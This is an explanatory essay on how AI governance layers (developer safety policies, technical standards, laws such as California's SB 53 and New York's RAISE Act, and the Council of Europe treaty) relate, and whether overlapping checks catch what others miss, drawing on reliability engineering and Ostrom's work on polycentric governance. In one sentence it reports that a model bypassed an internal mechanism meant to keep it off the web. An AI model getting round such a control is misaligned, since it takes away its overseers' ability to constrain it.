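# Should the layers of AI governance be consistent, or deliberately redundant and different?

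## What are the layers of AI governance, and in what ways can they agree or differ?

AI governance is the rules, institutions and practices by which companies, governments and international organisations try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. No single authority runs it. Its four layers are developers' policies, technical standards, law and international agreements. A company that trains one of the most capable models writes its own safety policy, may follow technical standards drafted by outside committees, must obey the law wherever it does business, and often operates in countries that have signed an international agreement on AI.

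All four layers can apply to a single act, such as the release of a new model, but nobody designed them as a set. Some people want them to match as closely as possible, so that a developer who does the work properly once meets every layer's requirements. Others want to keep them different, hoping that one layer will catch problems another misses. "Match" and "differ" can each mean several things, and those meanings need to be separated before anyone can judge between the two views.

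### The four layers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets capability thresholds and pairs each with protections. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The policy itself gives no outsider the power to enforce it. It also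 changes often. Anthropic's online version history lists five new versions between February and July 2026, including one in May that revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Technical standards come from specialist bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how internal audits run. Experts from national standards bodies write these standards, and independent auditors certify firms against them. Auditors can withdraw a certificate but cannot fine anyone. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency, is voluntary guidance. Standards gain force when a law or contract refers to them. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert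 dialogue in which one participant described a chain from public debate to principles, then to regulation, then to standards that show how to carry out the regulation. Other participants complained that civil society groups and small organisations find it hard to take part in the ISO process.

Law is the layer that carries penalties. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, explain how it takes account of national and international standards, and follow the framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million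 per violation, and the enforcement clause in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) counts a breach of the developer's own framework as a violation. Company frameworks came first, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* they served as a foundation for this law and for others in New York and the EU. The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2024, covers many more kinds of system, and the European Commission can fine general-purpose model providers that break it.

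The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is an example of an international agreement. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and a month later the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories. The convention does not yet bind them. It takes effect about three months after a fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from Council of Europe members, so the EU's does not count toward those three. In June 2026, the table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still had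 no entry-into-force date for the EU, and it listed Canada, Israel and Japan as having signed but not ratified. Once in force, the convention will bind states, and each state can either apply its obligations to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine declared on signing that it would take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

Some instruments fall between layers. In September 2026, the chief executives of five technology companies and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is backed by the White House but voluntary. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that it calls for internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. An idea can also move from one layer to another.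 Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord then called for similar steps across the industry. He proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles of future legislation.

Some writers use "layer" to mean a part of the technology to be governed, rather than a source of rules like the four described above. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) borrows a scheme from internet governance and divides the technology into infrastructure (chips, data centres), a logical layer (models and software) and a social layer (what people do with applications). Rules can also be sorted into more than four layers. A draft report that Tanner and colleagues discuss sorts policy instruments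 by how abstract they are, and finds that the number of distinct levels grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025.

### Differences between layers and differences within one

A company policy can conflict with a state law, and two state laws can conflict with each other. These two kinds of conflict are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies.

Anthropic's policy and California's SB 53 both concern catastrophic risk, but they define it differently. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53 sets a far lower threshold, which a single incident meets if a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic says it handles California's definition in separate compliance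 documents, so the company can accommodate this difference between layers.

California and New York, by contrast, are two authorities at the same layer, and neither can overrule the other. The EU and China are another such pair, but they are further apart because China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services also require output to uphold "core socialist values", an aim with no counterpart in the EU AI Act. A national law could settle differences between American states, and Congress and the White House have been arguing over whether it should. The EU and China can only negotiate over their differences because no legislature sits above them both.

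### How two rules can relate

Suppose a health ministry enforces a rule that developers must test a model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. If a national security agency then writes a rule on the same subject, the wording of the second rule determines how the two relate.

Suppose the agency adopts the ministry's definitions and accepts the same kind of test report. The rules are then *consistent*, meaning that their goals, definitions and requirements are compatible, so that meeting one helps to meet the other. Consistent rules need not be identical. Some participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe wanted "maps" between instruments. Such a map would show a firm that complying with the NIST framework, for example, also largely satisfies ISO/IEC 42001.

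The ministry and the agency now also *overlap*, meaning that both cover the same conduct. Overlap alone gives no protection, because if both officials read the same report from the developer's laboratory, and the laboratory botched the test, both will approve the model. *Redundancy* is overlap in which one check can still work when another fails. The agency would provide it by running a test with its own staff. A first check can fail in practice. Deutscher notes that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

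Suppose the agency's rule covers toxins as well as viruses and requires a new test after every major update. This is *divergence*, a difference between rules that address the same risk where a developer can still comply with all of them, in this case by running the longer test more often. One speaker in the dialogue distinguished genuine divergence from the temporary kind that appears when governments move in the same direction at different speeds.

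A *conflict* is worse. If the ministry orders developers to publish every test question and answer, while the agency forbids them to disclose anything that might help a weapon-maker, they cannot obey both. A less obvious conflict arises when developers can obey both rules, but one defeats the purpose of the other. For example, if the agency tests models on secret questions and the ministry, for the sake of openness, has developers publish those questions, companies can train their models to pass and the test becomes useless.

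A *gap* is conduct that no rule covers. The invented rule applies "before release", so a company could use an untested model internally for a year without breaking it, and the agency's rule has the same gap if it copies the phrase. Legislators sometimes leave gaps on purpose. In the findings that open AGORA's text of SB 53, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and they leave those models to later legislation.

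Overlap can also lead to *forum shopping*, which means choosing, among several available authorities, the one most likely to give the result one wants. If approval from either the ministry or the agency is enough, a developer will be tempted to apply to whichever asks fewer questions. Requiring both approvals removes the temptation, but also the saving in effort. SB 53 tries to find a middle course by letting a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal rule instead, but only if California has designated that rule as substantially equivalent or stricter.

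Several of these terms can apply to the same two rules. Consistency, divergence and conflict describe what the rules require, overlap and gap describe what they cover, and redundancy describes what happens when something goes wrong. For example, a ministry and an agency may share a definition of danger but use separate tests, which makes them consistent in one respect and divergent in another.

### Four things that can be the same or different

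Two regimes can agree on some aspects of a rule and differ on others. These aspects are its goal (the harm it is meant to prevent), its definitions and thresholds (which models and harms count), how compliance is checked, and who enforces it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely matches California's SB 53 on some points but not on others. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how New York rewrote its act in early 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. The state replaced its own test of who counts as a large developer with California's revenue figure and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

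| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models | The same |
| Definitions and thresholds | More than 10^26 operations; large developers have over $500 million in revenue | The same figures, with an exemption for academic institutions |
| Method of checking | Published framework and transparency reports; incident report within 15 days | The same documents; incident report within 72 hours; ownership statement every two years |
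| Enforcer | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues for up to $1 million per violation | New office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports; Attorney General sues for up to $1 million, then $3 million |

California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk may differ more than the row on definitions suggests. Morrison Foerster treat them as the same, but another law firm's alert, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), quotes a requirement that California's definition does not contain. In New York's clause on models that evade human control, the evasion must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". If the quotation is exact, a model that evades human control could meet California's definition but not New York's.

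Laws that share a goal can still cover different models if their thresholds differ. The EU AI Act as adopted presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore has extra duties under the EU Act, but the model falls outside SB 53.

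Methods can differ even when goals and definitions are the same. Both American laws leave the choice of tests to the developer, so the example here uses the invented rule. Suppose the ministry and the agency both aim to stop amateurs from making a pathogen, and both define a dangerous model as one that gets science undergraduates through laboratory steps they would otherwise fail. The ministry gives the model several hundred written questions and compares its score with that of trained virologists. The agency recruits students, gives half of them the model, and watches all of them work at the bench with a harmless organism. A model might do very well on the written questions but be little use at the bench, or the reverse. The two regimes can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model, though a developer can still comply with both.

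### The two positions

In its policy, Anthropic argues for consistency because if one developer paused for safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also recommends that countries harmonise their governance, including the standards of evidence they accept, "to avoid a race to the bottom". A strict country gains little if a model that fails its test can launch from a lax one. Some participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues report said that organisations put effort into reconciling overlapping duties when they could be improving their practices, and that the burden is greatest for small organisations and public bodies. In the United States, the Trump administration wants one federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws, according to Wiley's alert.

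Tanner and colleagues take the opposite view. The forum that held the dialogue had recommended in 2025 that governments expand the distributed landscape of AI governance instead of consolidating it, and the draft report discussed there argues that well-connected instruments can stay coherent without converging. According to the meeting's summary, harmonisation risks a drift towards the lowest common denominator, so jurisdictions need room to set higher standards and to share evidence of what works. This argument is strongest when little is known. If nobody yet knows which test best reveals a dangerous model, making a single test mandatory stops authorities from comparing alternatives, and they will all miss whatever that test misses.

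Anthropic and the dialogue's participants both fear weak rules, but Anthropic expects them where countries set rules separately, while the participants expect them where countries have to agree. Their positions still overlap, because the participants wanted room for differing rules but also asked for common taxonomies, benchmarks and conformity-assessment procedures, so that one country could recognise another's checks.

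## When does a second check catch what the first one missed?

The hope that one layer of governance will catch what another misses comes from engineering. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann was working out how to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the result most of them gave. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), engineers had until then tried to perfect each part, but von Neumann saw that a system could be more reliable than any of its parts.

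The political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government in his 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". Agencies fail now and then, as vacuum tubes do, so a government that wants reliable results may do better to let them overlap, though reformers tended to treat two agencies with one job as waste. Landau tells of a pilot who landed an airliner with a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft, and he credits the reliability of airliners to their being "very redundant". He expected the cost of overlap to be manageable, because it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability", a line that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes.

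Jonathan Bendor took up the argument in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces a passage in which he imagines a car whose brake circuits each fail one time in ten. With two independent circuits, the car loses its brakes one time in 100, and with three, one time in 1,000. According to the Portobello Bookshop's description, the book also draws on the economist William Niskanen for a different benefit, competition between agencies with the same job.

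### The arithmetic of missed dangers

Suppose three bodies examine every new AI model before release, any of them can block it, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss too, the probability that all three miss a dangerous model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each body's misses come from a cause that all three share. Perhaps they all rely on the developer's own test report, which is sometimes wrong. For 2% of dangerous models, this shared cause makes all three bodies miss the danger. Each body independently misses another 8%, and the chance that all three do so together is 0.08 cubed, or about 0.05%. The joint miss rate is therefore about 2%, some twenty times higher than before, even though each body is as reliable as it was. Engineers use the term *common-cause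 failure* for several checks failing together because they share a weakness.

More bodies of the same kind would barely help. A fourth would lower the joint miss rate from 2.05% to just over 2%, and no number of them could take it below 2%. Replacing one of the original three with a body that also missed 10% of dangerous models, but didn't share the others' weakness, would lower the rate to 0.26%. Even if the replacement missed half of all dangerous models, the rate would fall to 1.3%, because it could catch some of the models that the others all miss for the same reason. A different kind of check can therefore help more than additional similar checks, and sometimes more than a more accurate check of the same kind.

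The one-fifth share is only an illustration. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, NASA engineer Jones (2025) puts common-cause failures at about a tenth of all failures in engineered systems. With that share, about 1.1% of dangerous models would get past all three checks, still about ten times the rate expected if the checks were independent. Jones concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

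Downer gives examples from flight of backups failing together. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because it received a number too large for its software to handle. The identical backup was running the same software on the same data, so it shut down too. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane sank out of the cloud. The aviation industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. People who trust the figure they get by multiplying separate failure rates can end up dismissing the evidence against it.

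### The price in safe releases

A body that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a safe one by mistake, so adding more such bodies increases false alarms. Suppose each of the three independently blocks 5% of safe models. A safe model then gets past all three with probability 0.95 cubed, or about 86%, so together they block about 14% of safe models.

Changing the rule for combining the verdicts changes both errors. These figures assume independent mistakes throughout:

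| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must object | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The right rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous. Over 10,000 models, the veto stops between two and three more dangerous models than the majority rule, but it also blocks about 1,340 more safe ones. The veto is worth having only if releasing a dangerous model does at least roughly 500 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That may well be true of a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but it is unlikely for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

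In deciding whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, NASA officials risked either launching an unsafe shuttle or holding back a safe one. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends Landau's theory to cover both kinds of mistake, which statisticians call type I and type II errors, and uses it to study NASA's organisation before and after the accident. Calling an agency "more reliable" is ambiguous unless we specify which mistake it is trying to avoid. Adding a veto at each level, for example, makes an unsafe launch less likely but a needless delay more likely.

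Checks that use different criteria for danger will catch more dangerous models, but they will also wrongly block more safe ones. If a fifth of each body's false alarms had a shared cause, the three would wrongly block about 12% of safe models instead of 14%, because more of their false alarms would fall on the same models.

People may work around a check that gets in their way. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, observes that the most dedicated workers prop open locked doors and write down passwords, because finishing the job is certain and the danger is only possible. A check that often blocks harmless work gives people more reason to work around it.

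### Separate authors, common mistakes

Two checks can miss the same problems even if different people carry them out and never talk to each other. Computer scientists have tested whether working separately makes errors independent in *N-version programming*, where several teams write the same program separately, and all the versions are run and put to a majority vote. The method works as intended only if the teams make different mistakes.

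*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs, each written by a different student at the University of Virginia or the University of California at Irvine. The students worked from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

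Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided about 127 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Training at the same university doesn't explain the students' shared failures, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

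Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary oversights. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered one case and forgot the other. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so many people get them wrong. They also suggest that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the same is true of regulation, a danger that gets past a competent first check is more likely than the average danger to get past a competent second one.

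Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had limits. It used one problem and student programmers, and it showed that reliability may be lower than the theory predicts, not that voting is useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of inaccurate statements about it. According to Shape of Code, other researchers have since replicated the finding, with varying shares of common faults.

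The newest replication, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), used AI coding agents in place of students. It gave the original specification to agents from several companies and had them write in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many pairs of programs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

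Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The worst group failed only 419 times, but that is also the number of inputs on which programs failed together within each language. Voting removed the isolated errors and left the shared ones, much as we would expect when failures have shared causes.

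### Checkers who know about each other

Unlike brake circuits and computer programs, people change their behaviour when they know there is a backup. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less safe. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) identifies three ways redundancy can backfire.

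One is *common-mode error*, in which an added part brings down the whole system. Sagan, as reproduced by Farnam Street, illustrates it with jet engines. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are of a kind, such as fires, that also destroys the other engines. If each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000, a single-engine plane crashes on 10 flights in 10,000. A second engine cuts that to 8, but a third raises it to 12, because each extra engine is another that can catch fire. The equivalent among guards is an insider who works for the attackers. In AI regulation, it might be an extra inspector who leaks a developer's secrets.

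Another is *shirking*, when people make less effort because they expect others to make up for it. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, and none of them noticed the upside-down switches that apparently caused its crash. Norman guesses that the number of reviewers was part of the reason. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a better-documented case. Before a US Army major shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of a counter-terrorism task force knew that he had exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist. Each office thought the other was monitoring him, and neither was, though this was more a misunderstanding than laziness.

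*Overcompensation* means taking bigger risks because a backup exists. Sagan sees the Challenger disaster as an example. Each critical joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second in case the first leaked. On the eve of the launch, managers at the company that made the boosters wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold had stiffened both. Other writers blame pressure to launch on time, or rules that required better data than the worried engineers had. Whichever explanation is right, the two rings shared a weakness that the decision to launch didn't account for.

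Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied in the same journal that Sagan had shown what might happen but not how often it does. His paper, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), reworked Sagan's model of shirking. Sagan's model assumes that one guard alone is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard leaves the others 85% as effective as before. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, protection peaks at about 84% with two guards under Sagan's assumption. Under Bunn's, it peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly.

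No public data showed which of those curves was right. Bunn also noted that adding guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force would also have enough people to require two of them to be present for any critical task. To reduce the uncertainty, Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. He and Sagan later wrote that managers should not assume that more guards bring more security, and should never rely on a single protective measure.

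Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer model where administrators keep hiring guards until a site seems secure. With common-mode error alone, security rose at first and then fell, because the guard force grew too large for managers to supervise and attackers found it easier to plant insiders. Shirking alone wasted effort and made the insider problem worse, but it did not defeat the policy. Overcompensation alone did not backfire either, but it led administrators to open more risky facilities, which left the system more exposed to insiders.

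The conclusion about shirking depends partly on how far each guard's effectiveness is assumed to fall. In the conference version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan has it fall to 55% when the force is twice the needed size, and never lower. Ten guards then do the work of 10, 12 do the work of 8.4, and 20 do the work of 11. A modest increase in guards therefore reduces the total work done, but a large enough increase always overcomes the shirking. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanisms can interact, but not how strong they are in a real organisation.

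*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models when shirking outweighs the benefit of adding checkers. Each checker chooses how careful to be, weighing the effort against a punishment that falls on all of them if an error gets through. Adding a checker makes everyone less careful, but the total risk still falls if the marginal effort of care drops by more than 1% for each 1% rise in a checker's own miss rate. If it drops by exactly 1%, the total risk stays the same. For example, if one checker would miss 10% of errors, two would each miss about 32%, and together they would still miss 10%. If it drops by less than 1%, each added checker raises the total risk.

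An agency's goals may also differ from those of the legislature that created it. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models a legislature or other political principal that decides how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Using several agencies can help the principal get what it wants when none of them shares its goals. It helps less if even one agency's goals are already close to the principal's, and free-riding can make several agencies less effective than one. The principal may not need a second agency if it can take the task away from the first. By this reasoning, duplication is most useful where a legislature distrusts its regulators and cannot easily replace them.

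### When redundancy helps

Governments seldom plan overlap with this in mind. American federal programmes overlap heavily, with more than 80 for teacher quality alone. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), Doran traces this to congressional committees that protect their jurisdictions, and calls it an accident of how Congress works. Some legal scholars defend such overlap by comparing it to spare aircraft engines, on the ground that one programme should fail independently of another. But whether two programmes do fail independently has to be checked case by case.

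Redundancy helps when the checks have different weaknesses, and someone has to look for the weaknesses they share. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers search for ways several parts could fail together and then change the design. Jones's list of remedies includes different technologies, different manufacturers, and separate sources of power and control. For regulators, the equivalents would be different kinds of test, evidence that does not all come from the developer, and separate staff and budgets. Separate enforcers alone are not enough, since the student programmers also worked separately and their programs still failed together.

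Inspectors who apply the same written definition also share its gaps. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which researchers prepared two independent specifications for one program and compared them mathematically to find and repair faults in them before going further. In another project, the teams worked from specifications in three different specification languages, but one person had written all three, so they differed only in notation. Legislators who copy another state's definition and change the wording likewise get little protection from its gaps.

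Each checker also needs a task that is clearly its own and a reason to do it well. Fort Hood shows what can happen when two offices can each believe that the other has the job. Regulators are less able to rely on each other's verdicts if each records its own before seeing the rest, and they have more reason to be careful if they are held accountable for what they miss. The number of checkers should grow no faster than the capacity to supervise them. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, expanding that capacity along with the guard force stopped the policy from backfiring. Someone must also decide what to do when checks disagree. In aircraft, devices make this decision, and some of them have no backup. They "just have to work correctly," according to a report to the US aviation regulator that Downer quotes.

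Backups need regular use or testing, because an idle one can fail without anyone noticing. The rudder control on the Boeing 737 had a rarely used second slide, and in 1995 the aviation regulator warned that it could break undetected and leave an aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. An AI regulator that has never blocked a release could also have stopped working without anyone noticing. Mock attacks of the kind Bunn recommends would test this, for example by submitting a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing who finds it. Submitting the same model to several regulators would also show how often they miss it together.

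Such tests can measure failures that happen fairly often, but not very rare ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is extremely high, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Catastrophic AI accidents would be in that range if they are as rare as people hope. A regulator can still make its checks as different as possible, but it has no sound basis for multiplying their miss rates to estimate the risk.

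## What did Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues find about overlapping authorities?

Unlike engineered backups, most overlapping authorities grew up without anyone planning them as a set. An American metropolitan area in the 1950s might contain several cities, a county, special districts for particular services, and state and federal agencies, with nobody in charge of the whole. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) questioned the common belief that this arrangement was a problem in itself. They reported that reformers saw a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to replace it with one large government.

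The three scholars called such areas *polycentric*, meaning that they are governed by several centres of decision that are formally independent but take account of one another. Towns take account of their neighbours when they compete for residents, sign contracts, cooperate, or bring their disputes to a court. If they do so regularly, they can work as a coherent system without anyone directing them; otherwise the area is merely fragmented. In 1961 the scholars left it to research to find out which description fits a particular place.

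It also distinguished deciding what service to provide from producing that service. A small town can decide what policing its residents should have and then buy part of it from a larger neighbour, so it doesn't have to do everything on a small scale. But an authority has to be large enough to reach the causes of its problem. Pasadena could not control its own smog, because the conditions that produced it extended beyond the city limits.

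### The police studies

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to Vincent, had studied how public and private water users in California dealt with a groundwater basin where over-pumping was letting in seawater. In the 1970s she began studying the police. National commissions and other bodies were proposing to cut the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90%, and to set a minimum size of between 10 and 50 full-time officers. According to *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976), none of the major recommendations cited empirical evidence.

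When Indianapolis merged with the surrounding county, some towns kept their own police, which created a natural experiment. Elinor Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker compared three of these towns with three city neighbourhoods of similar size and population, and asked residents about their experiences with the police. The small forces did better on most measures and about as well on the others, according to Reason's *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution*.

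Three pairs make a small sample, and towns that kept their own police may have differed from city neighbourhoods in ways the matching didn't account for. But later studies in Chicago, St. Louis, Grand Rapids and Nashville had similar results. For example, Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compared a big-city force with two neighbourhood-sized departments serving Black residents. Across the range of indicators, no large central department in the five cities outperformed small ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

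These comparisons were about size. To study overlap, Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker surveyed 80 metropolitan areas in 31 states, drawn from the 200 that had fewer than 1.5 million people and lay within a single state. They found 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes. Half of the agencies that patrolled had 12 or fewer full-time employees.

Many of these agencies had formal authority over the same streets, but in practice they had usually divided the work. Some town forces patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight, and the county sheriff took over for the night. State police often covered the freeways and left other roads to local officers. In homicide cases, agencies tended to work together, with local officers supplying contacts and background and outside specialists gathering the physical evidence. *Policing Metropolitan America* (Ostrom, 1977), a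 longer report on the same survey, counts as duplication only the overlap that remained after such arrangements. In the median metropolitan area, no district had duplicated patrols, though in a quarter of the areas at least 14% of districts did.

The survey is therefore evidence that many authorities can coexist without wasting effort. Although the agencies' legal powers overlapped, most had arranged for only one of them to do a given job at a given time. This left little redundancy, so the survey is not evidence that a second authority catches what the first one misses.

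Small departments were best at putting officers on the street. Those with 10 or fewer officers assigned nearly all of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56%. At 10 p.m., the median town department with five to 10 officers had one officer on patrol for fewer than 2,400 residents, compared with one for more than 4,200 in the median large department.

Other services gained from scale. Only 8% of the agencies did their own laboratory analysis, 15% trained their own recruits and 11% ran their own jails for people awaiting trial. The rest relied on state agencies, larger departments or regional academies. Ostrom and Parks later found that metropolitan areas got more output from the same resources when many agencies worked directly with the public, and also when only a few supplied services such as radio communications and laboratory analysis.

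This combination saves money but brings back the problem of common-cause failure, because a faulty method at one crime laboratory would affect every department that sends it samples.

Ostrom and her co-authors warned that their police studies had not shown small departments to be more effective at protecting people, since nobody had yet demonstrated what the extra patrols achieved. Reformers drew on this research to support community policing, in which officers work closely with residents. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) cites later research that found such programmes generally ineffective, and attributes this to the way federal, state and local agencies responded to one another. Local forces may serve residents well when left alone, but less well when federal policy gives them other incentives.

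Even so, the studies shifted the burden of proof. By 1987 the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a federal body, had adopted much of the argument. Its report that year, *The Organization of Local Public Economies*, challenged decades of warnings about "fragmentation" and the advice to merge local governments.

### From fisheries to the climate

In the 1980s Elinor Ostrom moved on to common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and what one person takes is no longer available to others. She found that many communities had made their own workable rules, and she identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. The eighth concerns larger resources, whose users often organise in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones. She shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2009.

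In Maine's lobster fishery, the state provides redundancy because it can still act when a harbour's own rules fail. Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, describes how local groups of fishers, known as harbour gangs, control who may fish and make some of the day-to-day rules. State law protects the breeding stock, and state regulators have stepped in when local failures threatened the fishery.

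In an argument that Carlisle quotes, Ostrom supposes that every new fishing policy has a one in ten chance of failing. If one agency governs a whole coast, the whole coast has a one in ten chance of suffering, but if three independent authorities each govern a stretch of it, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000.

The figures resemble those for the independent checks described earlier, but three inspectors who examine the same model back one another up, while three authorities on separate stretches of coast cannot protect the fish in another's stretch. Dividing the coast makes a total collapse much less likely, but the chance of at least one stretch failing rises from 10% to about 27%. On average, a tenth of the coast fails either way.

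The value of that exchange depends on whether damage stays where it starts. A failed fishery can recover with fish from further along the coast, and its neighbours can see what went wrong. But if a failure anywhere harms everyone, as it would if an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, the 27% is the figure that matters. Three countries with separate rules would then be less safe than one country with a single rule of the same quality, unless each could also stop models that the others had let through.

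Ostrom applied the idea to climate change in papers she published in 2010. She argued that cities, firms and regions don't need to wait for a worldwide treaty, because cutting emissions often benefits them directly, for example through cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Many smaller efforts would let people try different policies, learn from the results and build the trust that later cooperation needs. She did not think these efforts made a global agreement unnecessary.

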